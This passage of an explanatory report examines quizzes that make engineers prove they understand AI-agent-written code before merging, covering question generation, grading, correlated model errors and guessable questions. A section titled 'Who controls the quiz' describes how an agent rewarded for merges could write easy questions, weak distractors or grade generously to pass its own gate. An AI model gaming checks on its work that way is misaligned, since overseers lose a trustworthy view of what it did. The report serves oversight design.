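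The main weakness of static analysis is that it reveals little about the purpose of code. It can recognise a few standard patterns, such as a condition that prevents division by zero, and choose a ready-made description as the correct answer. But in *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas (2024) generated 399 questions from 60 short Python programs, and only 16 of the questions were about the purpose of a line, because few of the programs contained a suitable pattern.

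The same weakness appears on a much larger scale in Scratch, a language in which children build programs from coloured blocks. In *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs*, Obermüller and Fraser (2025) designed 30 types of question and generated 54 million questions from 600,913 projects. In a trial with 34 ninth-graders, those who answered more questions correctly tended to write better programs. The computer can generate questions about the purpose of a loop or a script, but pupils have to answer them in free text, which somebody still has to grade.

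### Free generation and templates

Language models can ask about purpose and about kinds of code that no template anticipates. There are two main ways to use them. In *free generation*, the model reads the diff, decides what to ask, and writes the answer options and the answer key. Commit Comprehension Gate and PR Quiz use this method. In the *template method*, people write questions with blanks in advance, and the model finds the right piece of code and fills in the blanks.

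Free generation works for any kind of change, and a good model could write most of the strong items in the table, but nothing in the method prevents it from writing the weak ones too. The method also relies on the model to work out the answer keys. When Lehtinen and colleagues gave their 399 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both models made mistakes like those of novice programmers. Newer models are far better at this. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI 60 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions about short programs, and all six answered every question correctly. A 400-line diff that depends on other files is a harder test. If the code can run, running it is still a better way to get the answer to a tracing question than asking a model.

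*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) gives the most detailed example of the template method. In its experiment, 54 computer science students each built a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used a coding agent that edited their files. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Each student then got up to 12 questions about their own code and could see only the parts of it quoted in the questions.

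Six questions tested recall. Three asked the student to select the page elements, style rules or functions that their code contained. The other three, like the strong recognition item in the table, showed two snippets that did the same thing and asked which one was the student's. The correct answers came from random parts of the student's code, and GPT-5.2 wrote the wrong answers.

The other six questions tested reasoning. Balepur and colleagues chose three pieces of code that every student had to write: the element that displays the game's status, the rule that centres the page, and the function that draws the board. For each piece, they wrote one question template about its purpose and one about the effect of a change. GPT-5.2 only had to find the piece in the student's files and insert the right names into the template. One template asks what would happen if the status element's identifier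 were renamed and nothing else changed. The correct answer is that the status would never update, because the rest of the code would still use the old name. If a student had not attempted a requirement, the system left out the questions about it.

Balepur and colleagues audited the questions that the students received. For the recall items, a question passed if the student's code contained the supposedly correct answers and none of the distractors. Results for the chatbot and agent groups were as follows:

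| What they checked | Chatbot group | Agent group |
|---|---|---|
| Style rules and functions | 99% passed | 100% passed |
| Page elements (random sample of 60 questions) | 94% passed | 95% passed |
| Choice between two snippets | 98% passed | 100% passed |
| Keys to reasoning questions (20 per group) | 100% correct | 100% correct |

One of the 40 reasoning questions showed the wrong function, though the question still made sense and its answer key was correct. Of 30 more questions checked from the chatbot group, one had the same mistake.

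These are good results, but Balepur and colleagues audited their own questions. Every student had also built the same game, so the researchers knew in advance that each project would contain a status element and a function to draw the board. A merge gate has to handle changes whose contents aren't known in advance, although a payments company could write templates for its recurring kinds of change, such as retries, refunds and database updates. Even if only 5% of questions are defective, about 14% of three-question quizzes will contain at least one, assuming the errors are independent.

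A question with a correct key can still fail to test whether a student understands the project. In one of the purpose templates, students see a style rule and have to explain how it determines which parts of the page it applies to. Anyone who knows CSS, the language for styling web pages, can answer without having seen the project. A fixed key may also be wrong for some students' code. Another template's key is that removing a centring instruction would move the page's content to the left, but that might not happen if the code centres the content in two ways.

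The experiment also gives a reason to try out each kind of question before relying on it. The agent group scored lower on three of the four kinds, but the two groups were level on questions about the effect of a change, which Balepur and colleagues suspect were too easy.

### Wrong options that somebody might believe

A multiple-choice question is only as hard as its distractors. The tracing item about the payment function would be easy if the wrong options were 50 requests and 900 requests. It is much harder if each distractor is the result of a specific misreading:

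- three requests and 14 seconds, for someone who reads `<=` as `<`;
- four requests and 14 seconds, for someone who assumes that the function doesn't pause after its last failure;
- four requests and 8 seconds, for someone who thinks that every pause lasts two seconds.

With these options, a wrong answer also shows what the approver misunderstood, and the gate can point them to the relevant line.

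Yeltekin and Bauer tested whether a model can write such distractors, starting from a public catalogue of 30 misconceptions about Python. For each misconception, Claude Fable 5 wrote one multiple-choice and one true-or-false question, with at least one wrong answer that someone with the misconception would choose. One question uses a program that checks whether a list has any items and whether the first item is 1. Python skips the second check if the list is empty, so the program prints "safe". Someone who believes that Python always makes both checks would expect an error, which is one of the distractors.

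Yeltekin and Bauer checked all 60 questions by hand and had to revise four to better fit the misconceptions the questions were based on. That rate is low, but somebody still has to read the questions, and a gate that writes a new quiz for every pull request doesn't allow for that. Yeltekin and Bauer tested the questions only on models, so it isn't known whether people with these misconceptions would choose the intended wrong answers.

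The rainfall study gives some evidence that students who answer incorrectly tend to choose distractors based on plausible mistakes. Of the 36 students who got the error-handling question wrong, 33 chose the line that opens the protected block of code, which was often directly above the correct line. Only three chose the other type of distractor, a line outside the block. Some wrong answers to the purpose question also seem to have come from superficial reading. One line asked the user for input and mentioned how to end the program, and Lehtinen and colleagues suspect that this wording led students to choose "is a condition for ending the program".

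A catalogue of beginners' mistakes is of limited use for testing professional engineers, most of whom no longer make them. Engineers are more likely to misunderstand the particular change, and the agent's summary is a good source of possible misunderstandings. A question generator could work out what someone would believe after reading only the summary, and use that belief as a wrong answer choice wherever the code does something different.

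### Written and spoken answers

If a gate takes written answers, as PR Guard does, the approver might have to explain in two sentences what happens when the processor's reply is lost. The grader can accept a wrong explanation or reject a correct one.

A grader may fail people who understand the code but explain it badly. Many students in the beginners' course were not native English speakers, and Lehtinen and colleagues often could not tell whether a student was confused or had just worded the answer poorly. One student wrote that "event listeners are activated" when a page opens. This could mean the program sets up the code that will respond to clicks, which is correct, or it runs that code immediately, which is wrong.

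Model graders have made errors. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes a GPT-4 grader for questions in which students explain code in plain English. The researchers aimed for an accuracy above 80% and wanted to check the grader against at least 20 student answers. If a grader were 80% accurate and its errors were independent, it would grade all three answers in a three-question quiz correctly only about half the time. GPT-4 is several generations old and newer models probably do better, but a team should measure its own grader's accuracy before letting it block merges.

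*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) compared grading by several models with grading by teaching assistants on a bioinformatics course. The models showed little bias on easy questions, but most were significantly more generous than the assistants on difficult ones. In an approval quiz, generous grading of the hardest questions would produce false passes where a team most needs to know whether the approver understands the change.

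*Code Generation Based Grading* (Smith and Zilles, 2023) proposes grading a student's explanation of code by having a model write new code from it, then testing whether that code behaves like the original. This avoids relying on a model's opinion of the explanation, but the model may fill in details that the person left out. From the words "retry a failed payment three times, waiting longer each time", a capable model could write something close to the payment function, and the person would get credit for having read the summary.

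A chatbot can respond to a vague answer with another question. Frankford and colleagues sorted 12 systems for questioning students about code into four that used rules or templates, three that used only language models, and five that combined the two. The template systems were consistent but became repetitive and couldn't handle unfamiliar code. The systems that used only language models could follow up on an answer, but they sometimes produced false statements about the code or graded similar answers differently. Frankford and colleagues favour combining the two approaches, using program analysis for the facts and a language model for the conversation.

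Follow-up questions can also give away the answer, because developers train general-purpose models to be helpful. Suppose an approver says that the payment function "just tries again", and the chatbot replies, "Does it use the same transaction number each time?" The approver will probably look at line 4 and give a good answer. They will understand the change better, but nobody can tell from the transcript whether they would have noticed the problem by themselves.

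In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) used three AI agents to examine a whole class on their own programs. One agent conducted the examination, one reviewed the code without seeing the examination, and one graded the examination without direct access to the code. Across 216 submissions, examination scores had almost no correlation with code quality (−0.07) and a moderate correlation with the students' grade averages (0.42).

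The first result suggests that questioning people about their code measures something that inspecting the code does not. The second is harder to interpret. Good students may have understood their programs better, or they may just be better at talking about programs. Separating the examiner from the grader may also introduce grading errors. A grader without direct access to the code relies on the examiner to challenge false statements, so a fluent but wrong account could earn a high mark.

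At a workshop described in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), computing teachers' most consistent objection to live questioning was that it doesn't scale to large classes. AI examiners largely remove the financial part of that objection. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) reports on spoken examinations of 73 students in two classes, with grading costs below one dollar per examination. Three models graded each transcript separately, then revised their scores after reading one another's. This can correct one model's mistake, but it helps less if all three are too generous. For a company, as with other quizzes, the main burden would be the time its reviewers spend.

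### Whether the code stays on the screen

Balepur and colleagues hid the students' code to test what they remembered. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) used the other common arrangement, which leaves the code visible and limits the time. They studied how help from an AI model affects the mental effort of reading code. Twenty computer science students each read six pieces of Java code, about 30, 45 or 70 lines long, and could consult Google's Gemini about three of them.

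After each piece of code, the students answered four multiple-choice questions without Gemini. The questions covered changing the code, summarising it, working out what it does when it runs, and its structure. Students had two to three minutes for all four, depending on the length of the code. White and colleagues set these limits so that students would read the code before the quiz rather than during it.

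A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder buzzed every few seconds throughout, and the student pressed a button in response. Slower presses indicate that the main task is taking more attention. Students reacted 11.2% more slowly overall when they had Gemini's help, and still 6.9% more slowly during the quiz, when Gemini was no longer available. They did not rate these tasks as significantly more demanding. White and colleagues think that students who used Gemini had a weaker grasp of the code and so had to work harder during the quiz, but tiredness from switching between the code and the chatbot might also explain their slower reactions then.

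Students averaged 3.22 out of 4 on the quiz with Gemini and 3.23 without, and they got full marks on at least half of the tasks in both conditions. With scores so close to the maximum, the quiz could hardly have detected a moderate difference in understanding. Yet about a quarter of the students described reading Gemini's explanations instead of the code. Some of them may have understood the code well from the explanations, but the questions may also have been easy enough to answer by glancing back at the code, which was at most 70 lines long.

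White and colleagues did not test hidden code, and Balepur and colleagues did not test visible code, so neither experiment shows which arrangement measures understanding better. Hiding the code also tests memory. A time limit reduces last-minute reading, but it puts slow readers at a disadvantage and restricts which questions a quiz can include. White and colleagues allowed 30 to 45 seconds per question. Berdy needs about two minutes for a question on how Mergify's program behaves, and an approver might need as long to work out that the payment function sends four requests and pauses for 30 seconds. If a gate allowed only half a minute, most approvers could finish mainly the questions about names.

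## When the model that did the work also writes the questions

In Litt's routine, one agent writes the code, the explanation and the quiz. Commit Comprehension Gate sends the diff to Claude in a new conversation, but if a Claude agent wrote the change, the same model is still writing questions about its own work. Even if the questions are well written, the answer key can repeat the agent's mistake, the quiz can leave out a problem the agent missed, and a pass may show only that the approver remembers the explanation.

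### A mistake in the answer key

Suppose the agent had written `<` instead of `<=` on line 3 of the payment function:

```
 3      while attempts < max_retries:
```

The specification asks for an original request and up to three retries, but the agent's code gives up after two retries. The agent misreads the limit in its code as inclusive, so it writes in its summary that payments retry up to three times. It then writes a quiz question asking how many requests the function sends if the processor never replies, and marks four as the correct answer, although the function sends three.

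An engineer who trusted the summary adds three retries to the original request, answers "four" and passes, while a colleague who read the code answers "three" and fails. If the model that writes the quiz also explains answers marked wrong, the colleague may get an explanation that they misread the symbol on line 3. The question has produced a false pass and a false fail, and the gate has blocked the only person who could notice the fault.

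Current models would rarely misread a line this simple. A mistake is more likely when a limit's meaning depends on something outside the diff, such as whether a library's "maximum attempts" setting counts the original request.

The closest research concerns automated tests. Like a quiz question, a test sets up a situation and states the expected answer. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examined tests that five models wrote for faulty programs, which were themselves written by models for standard programming tasks. The five were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, while tests written by models that could see the faulty code detected about 14%. Giving a model the task description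 along with the code improved detection by only about two percentage points over the code alone.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code and checked its own drafts, it wrote almost twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults. In many cases, the tests written from the description triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently, which suggests that they detected more faults because their expected results were correct. A question generator that has seen faulty code may therefore ask about the right part of it and still mark the wrong answer as correct.

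Seeing faulty code may affect a model's tests more than having written it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*. When the models were given a task description and correct code, 74% of their tests were correct, compared with 47% when the code was incorrect. Incorrect code lowered accuracy by 17.1 points when it came from elsewhere and by 8.5 points when the model had written it. The results varied widely between models, but they don't support the idea that a model is especially bad at noticing its own mistakes. Giving the same faulty code to a different model may therefore not help much.

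### Problems that never become questions

In the original payment function, line 4 causes the double charge. An agent without information about the card processor's rules has no basis for writing a question about that line, so its quiz will cover the retries, the pauses and the unpaid order instead. An approver can answer every question correctly and release the function with the fault still in it.

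A careful reader can object to a wrong answer in the key, but the results don't show that a question is missing. The quiz may even direct attention away from a fault it leaves out, because approvers could reasonably assume that it covers the riskiest parts of the change.

A model can also fail to test something that it handled correctly. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services and write tests for them. All the services were correct. To see what the tests would catch, the researchers made faulty versions with 46 planted faults in total. One service used an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment system recognise a repeated request. Claude correctly tied each key to a user but never tested this, so its tests missed a version that tied the key to a login session. They also missed a similar fault in how the service divided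 results into pages. A second copy of Claude, which had not seen the first one's conversation, caught these two faults in 6 of 10 attempts.

Model-written tests often contain wrong answers or omit cases. *TestPrism* (2026) examined 286 failed attempts at writing tests and attributed 50% to faulty checks and 35% to gaps in what the tests covered. One set of poker tests never compared a straight starting with an ace against three of a kind, so it accepted a program that scored that straight incorrectly.

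Faults that appear only after a particular sequence of events are easy to miss. In an example from *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026), a program that should copy one list to another instead makes both names refer to the same list. A test reveals the fault only if it copies a list, changes one of the two, and then checks the other. None of the 16 model-written tests did all three. A three-question quiz has even less room for such sequences.

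### When the explanation contains the answers

Sion and April write S for the specification and Ŝ for the builder's interpretation of it. If an agent bases its code, explanation and quiz on Ŝ, a perfect score shows that the approver's answers agree with Ŝ, but not that Ŝ agrees with S. If the explanation also covers every question, the approver could get a perfect score without opening the code.

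This is a problem even when the agent has made no mistakes. An approver who uses the agent's summary to answer the weak questions about the payment function has learned something true, which may be enough for Litt's aim of keeping up with a system. But those answers do little to check the agent's work, because the approver has relied entirely on the agent's account of it.

Writing a summary doesn't help a model detect a fault either. Konstantinou and colleagues also had models summarise the faulty code before writing tests, hoping this would bring out the code's intended behaviour. All five models still detected fewer faults than they did from the task description alone.

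### How much a second model adds

A team could have a second model write the questions or check the answer keys. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On Hugging Face the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even after accounting for who made them. These models all date from 2025 or earlier. If the pattern holds for newer ones, better models will write fewer wrong answer keys, but a second model checking them will be more likely to accept those that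 remain.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10% of wrong answer keys. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same wrong key only 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%, so the second model would miss 42% of the first one's mistakes. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce the joint error rate to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second model that accepts only 5% of wrong keys would reduce it to 2.9%. A more accurate checker can therefore reduce joint errors more than a less similar one.

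Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlations in this example among 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families, rather than the same one, lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

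Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes in a panel of k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

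With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, a panel of two would be equivalent to about 1.4. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. However, "right" meant matching the majority view of 100 people, and some sentence pairs are open to dispute, whereas questions about what code does usually have a definite answer.

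Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two programs for the same problem failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance, especially if the same model wrote both. The overlap was even greater for inputs at the edge of the permitted range, where off-by-one errors tend to appear. Taking the majority answer of five programs gave 44% of the reliability improvement that would have been possible if failures were independent, but only 24% when one model wrote all five.

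*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found open-ended problems in mathematics and code that none of 67 frontier models solved, so no way of voting or choosing among those models could have produced the right answer.

### What each remedy fixes

The wrong retry limit and the double charge call for different remedies.

| Remedy | Wrong retry limit | Double charge |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh generator that never sees the explanation | Probably gives the right key, unless it also misreads line 3 | Helps if the generator spots the problem |
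| Running the code to set the key | Corrects the key to three requests | No help if nobody asks about it |
| Questions from the specification | Can show that the code breaks the three-retry rule | Helps if the specification rules out a second charge |
| A pool of questions held by people | Helps if the pool covers limits | Helps if the pool covers lost replies |
| A way to contest the key | Lets the careful engineer report the fault | No help without a question to contest |

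Sion and April provide some of the best evidence for starting a new conversation. The builder's tests detected 85% of the planted faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5, working in a fresh context, detected 95%, while GPT-5.5 in the same role detected 85%. The comparison involved only one model from each company, so it doesn't show that changing companies is generally useless. The builder and the fresh copy of Claude also did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults, so most of the difference between them came from a few faults. Starting a new conversation is still easy, though the team also has to withhold the pull request's description and any code comments that repeat the explanation.

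Running the code shows what it does, but not whether that behaviour is correct. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past pull requests from three open-source projects and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests and revise them until they passed. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests treated the faulty behaviour as correct, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. One fault made an ordinary function call fail with an error, and the test recorded that error as the expected result. A quiz that takes its answer key from running the code would also record the error as the expected result.

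A gate could improve this method by asking the generator to predict each answer before running the code. In the off-by-one example, the generator would predict four requests and the run would produce three. The mismatch would show, before anyone took the quiz, that either the generator had misread the code or the code was faulty.

A question based on the specification is about what the code should do. Models seem able to distinguish this from what the code actually does, at least when they can't see the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026), a pilot with ten real bugs and five models, found that expected answers written from the requirements followed those requirements more closely than they followed the program. In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, even deliberately vague task descriptions led to better tests than showing the model the faulty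 code.

The best method in that study still missed three-quarters of the faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models explicit specifications and inputs known to trigger the faults, and the resulting tests still detected at most about 30% of them. Some changes have no written specification, and if the agent wrote the specification too, the questions again depend on the agent's interpretation.

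Specifications also leave things out. When Sion and April's verifiers worked from the specification alone, 91% of runs produced at least one open question about it. An approver could answer these questions directly, which may be more useful than answering a quiz question with a fixed answer.

A pool of questions kept by people can cover problems that a company has met before. Sion and April propose a related document, a "verification contract", which lists what independent evidence must show before the team accepts the software. A person approves the contract before any code exists. Their example includes the rule that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction. A payments company could turn this rule into a standard question for every change to its payment code: if the processor charges the card but its reply gets lost, what stops a second charge? The question would appear even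 if the agent hadn't noticed the problem. However, somebody must maintain the pool and work out the right answer for each change, and the pool won't cover problems that nobody at the company has thought of.

Letting approvers contest an answer key mainly helps careful engineers. It works best if a person reviews the objection or the code is run to check it, since the generator may repeat its mistake. In Sion and April's experiment, the builder could reject a failed test that contradicted the specification. One such objection was that the testing software was calling some tests without the inputs they needed. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. They found it only after the runs had ended, so a team should investigate objections promptly rather than just record them. Approvers may also contest a correct key to get past the gate, and they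 are unlikely to contest a wrong key that lets them through.

### Who controls the quiz

If an agent's task is complete once its pull request merges, the agent should not control the quiz that the approver must pass first. An agent that writes the questions, grades the answers or decides when a quiz is necessary can get its change merged by making the quiz easier or skipping it, without improving the approver's understanding. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Training that rewards an agent for merged changes will reinforce whatever behaviour leads to merges, which may include writing easy questions, offering obviously wrong options and grading generously.

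Sion and April adapt three kinds of independence from a standard for critical software. Technical independence means the checker doesn't share the builder's conversation or materials. Managerial independence means the builder can't start, configure or stop the checker. Incentive independence means the checker gains nothing from the builder's success. Their experiment compared different contexts and models, so it offers no evidence on how much incentives matter.

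Training a question generator to raise approvers' pass rates would create a similar problem. Suppose 60 out of 100 approvers understand a change. A demanding question might get correct answers from 54 of them and from 10 of the other 40, for a pass rate of 64%. An easy question, such as which part of the system the change affects, might get 98 correct answers. The demanding question is much better at distinguishing approvers who understand the change from those who don't, but the training would favour the easy one. This is an argument from how such training works, not an observed result.

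A manager can create the same pressure without any model training by picking whichever quiz tool delays the fewest merges. Rewarding low pass rates instead would favour obscure questions and wrong answer keys. It would be better to reward questions for how well they distinguish approvers who understand the change from those who don't. That requires a separate measure of understanding, such as whether approvers can find planted faults, which is much harder to collect than a pass rate.

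## Answering correctly without reading the work

Testing whether people can pass a quiz without seeing the change it covers is much easier than measuring whether approvers understand the change. The guessability of a quiz is the share of its questions that people answer correctly without seeing the work. For four-option questions, this would be 25% if every option looked equally likely. It is often higher because questions contain construct-irrelevant cues, which are features that reveal the answer to someone who lacks the knowledge being tested.

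### How one question gives away its answer

Balepur and colleagues published one version of their question about renaming the status display's identifier, in which `status` becomes `game-status` and nothing else changes. Slightly reworded, the options are:

- A. The logic for turns and wins would change.
- B. The status display would vanish.
- C. The status display would be able to update.
- D. The status display would never update.

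C and D contradict each other, so one of them must be true. The question has only one correct answer, which rules out A and B. Someone who correctly rules out e of n options has a 1/(n − e) chance of guessing the answer, so the chance here rises from 25% to 50% without any knowledge of programming. Considering why the question was asked raises it further. People seldom ask about a change that has no effect, and C describes a display that works as usual, so the answer is probably D.

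A web developer doesn't need these tricks to answer the question. Developers can read in the question that the code finds the display by its identifier, and they know that looking up an element by its old identifier fails after the identifier changes. The students saw an excerpt of their code with the question, but an experienced developer could have answered correctly without it.

Balepur and colleagues had tried to prevent cues by telling the model to keep the options similar in length, tone and structure, and to avoid words such as "stay" and "no longer", which might reveal how the code currently behaves. Avoiding such words probably explains why option C has the odd phrase "would be able to update" where most people would write "would still update". But they didn't mention opposite options in the instructions, and option A contains "change", a word they had told the model to avoid.

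Other cues can slip into a quiz just as easily. These questions about the payment function all have one:

| Cue | Question | What gives the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible distractors | What happens after the last failed request: the function marks the order as unpaid, deletes the customer's account or shuts down the server? | Only the first is something payment software might sensibly do |
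| Longer, more precise key | What does line 10 do: send an email, end the loop, or set the order's status to "unpaid" once every permitted request has failed? | The writer added detail to make the key strictly correct |
| Grammatical fit | After a timeout, the function increases an: attempt count, retry limit or transaction number? | Only "attempt count" can follow "an" |
| Repeated wording | Which setting limits the retries: `max_retries`, `order.total` or `request_id`? | "Retries" appears in both the question and the key |
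| Another question | How many requests can the function send? (The next question begins "After the fourth and last request…") | The second question answers the first |
| General knowledge | Why does the function wait before it tries again? | Engineers know the usual reason |

Careful editing can remove the first five. General knowledge is harder to deal with, because approvers are supposed to have it.

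### Reading tests without the reading

Researchers have studied this problem in reading tests for decades. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues gave American undergraduates reading questions from the SAT, a university admission test, without the passages they were about (*Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, 1990). The students still scored well above chance, and those with higher verbal SAT scores did better. Katz and colleagues concluded that the questions substantially measured something other than reading comprehension.

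Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked students how they answered the questions without reading the passages. Most often, students chose answers that were consistent with the other questions, or worked out the missing passage's theme from the whole set of questions and answers. These strategies also worked better than the others they reported. According to Education Week (1994), 350 students took the test without the passages, and Powers and Wilson compared their answers with those of 10,000 students who had them. The gap reached 21 percentage points on some questions. That may understate how much the passages helped, because Powers and Wilson had chosen students with strong verbal skills for the group without them.

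Freedle and Kostin disputed in 1994 that such results discredit the SAT. Katz and Lautenschlager replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, and Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, went on to examine how the other questions in a set help people guess. The SAT can be defended on the grounds that a student who reconstructs a passage's theme from scattered questions is using some of the reading ability the test is supposed to measure. That defence doesn't work for an approval quiz, which is supposed to measure knowledge of one particular change. An engineer skilled enough to reconstruct the change from three questions could pass without reading the code.

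*Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* examines questions written for the revised SAT. People again did much better than chance without the passages, and the paper classed more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

Test writers have long had rules against most of these cues. In 1989, Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing published 43 rules, which the Schreyer Institute's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules* reproduces. Under these rules, writers should keep options similar in length, avoid grammatical clues and absurd options, and not let one item give away the answer to another. They should also avoid "clang associations" (options that echo words in the question) and words such as "never" and "always". In *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002) reduced the list to 31 guidelines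 after comparing it with 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews. The online summary *Haladyna (2002)* lists "pairs or triplets of options" among the clues to avoid.

The question about the status display breaks two of these rules, because two of its options are opposites and one of those contains "never". The two cues conflict. Experienced test-takers tend to distrust "never" because absolute statements are often false, but on this question that habit would lead them to the wrong answer.

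### Measuring what the work adds

Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, turned the SAT comparison into a simple measure:

text informativity = answerability − guessability

Answerability is the share of questions that people answer correctly with the text in front of them. If people get 90% right with the text and 85% without it, the text adds only five percentage points, and a high score is poor evidence that someone has read it.

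Säuberli and Clematide used questions about simplified German news articles. Some questions came from a published language course, and GPT-4 and the open-weight model Llama 2 wrote the others. Six native speakers judged whether each answer option was correct, first without the article and then with it. Informativity is the share of judgements they got right with the article minus the share they got right without it. Random guessing would get half the judgements right, so informativity could hardly exceed 0.5 unless the options misled people. It was 0.294 for the human-written questions, 0.259 for GPT-4's and 0.187 for Llama 2's. The native speakers covered only ten articles, and the 95% confidence intervals for the human-written questions (0.220 to 0.367) and GPT-4's (0.193 to 0.328) overlapped widely.

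Both models are several generations old, so the scores don't show how guessable a current model's questions are. Two other findings are more likely to remain relevant. People guessed answers mainly from general knowledge, because many questions asked about well-known events. Questions about what the text itself said were harder to guess, and the models wrote fewer of them. The native speakers also rated each question's quality, and these ratings had no clear relationship with guessability. GPT-4's questions received the top rating most often, although they were easier to guess than the human-written ones. A team therefore can't judge how guessable questions are just by checking whether they look good.

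Säuberli and Clematide acknowledge that a question can score high on this measure without testing understanding. If the correct option repeats the text's wording, people need the text to answer, but they only need to match words. The question about which error makes the payment function try again could have high informativity for this reason.

People who test an approval quiz without seeing the diff should still get the pull request's title and the agent's summary, since an approver who skipped the diff would have both. For example, they could work out from the summary alone that the payment function can send four requests.

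### Two students and twelve questions

In a small check of their own questions, Balepur and colleagues had two students answer 12 recall questions about code without seeing it. The students got 38% right, where chance was 50%. If both answered all 12, that is 9 correct answers out of 24.

This result establishes very little. Two people answering by coin toss would score that low or lower about 15% of the time, so it doesn't show that the distractors were especially misleading. The 95% confidence interval for guessability would run from about 21% to 57% if all 24 answers were independent, and the real uncertainty is greater because both students answered the same questions. The check makes a glaring giveaway unlikely, but it couldn't have detected a modest one. It also covered only recall questions, not reasoning questions such as the one about the status display. Balepur and colleagues did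 not report another blind test of the questions used in the experiment.

Even a modest giveaway can change what a score means. Suppose people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess the rest with a success rate of g. Their expected score, s, and the share they know are then:

s = k + (1 − k)g

k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

Students who had used the coding agent correctly picked their own snippet from a pair 59.3% of the time. If they would guess correctly 50% of the time, this suggests that they recognised about 19% of the snippets. If they would guess correctly 55% of the time, the estimate falls to about 10%. The two-student check could not detect this five-point difference in the guessing rate, which is enough to roughly halve the estimate.

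### Answers that are common in text

Some cues may help a computer but not a person. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested whether correct answers tend to be more common in a large body of text than wrong ones. For each question, they used only the answer options to retrieve five related passages from Wikipedia, then assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. They counted the option with the most passages as the most common.

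Always choosing that option beat chance on all four sets of science questions with their original distractors, by 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points. Zotos and colleagues then had language models write new distractors. With distractors from Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, the strategy beat chance by up to 14.0 points, and usually by more than with the original distractors. With distractors from Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it scored between 5.6 points below chance and 1.2 points above. The largest Qwen model was no better at avoiding the cue than the smallest. A team that switches to a different question generator should check for cues again, even if the new model is more capable.

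People probably can't use this cue by picking the option that sounds most familiar. Zotos and colleagues showed 106 people the options without the questions and asked which term most people would recognise. For most sets, the correct answers were no more recognisable than the distractors, and the more common terms were sometimes less recognisable. The cue also didn't predict which questions students found easier. All the questions tested scientific facts, so the results may not apply to code, where many of the names exist only in one company's software.

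### Software that looks for flawed questions

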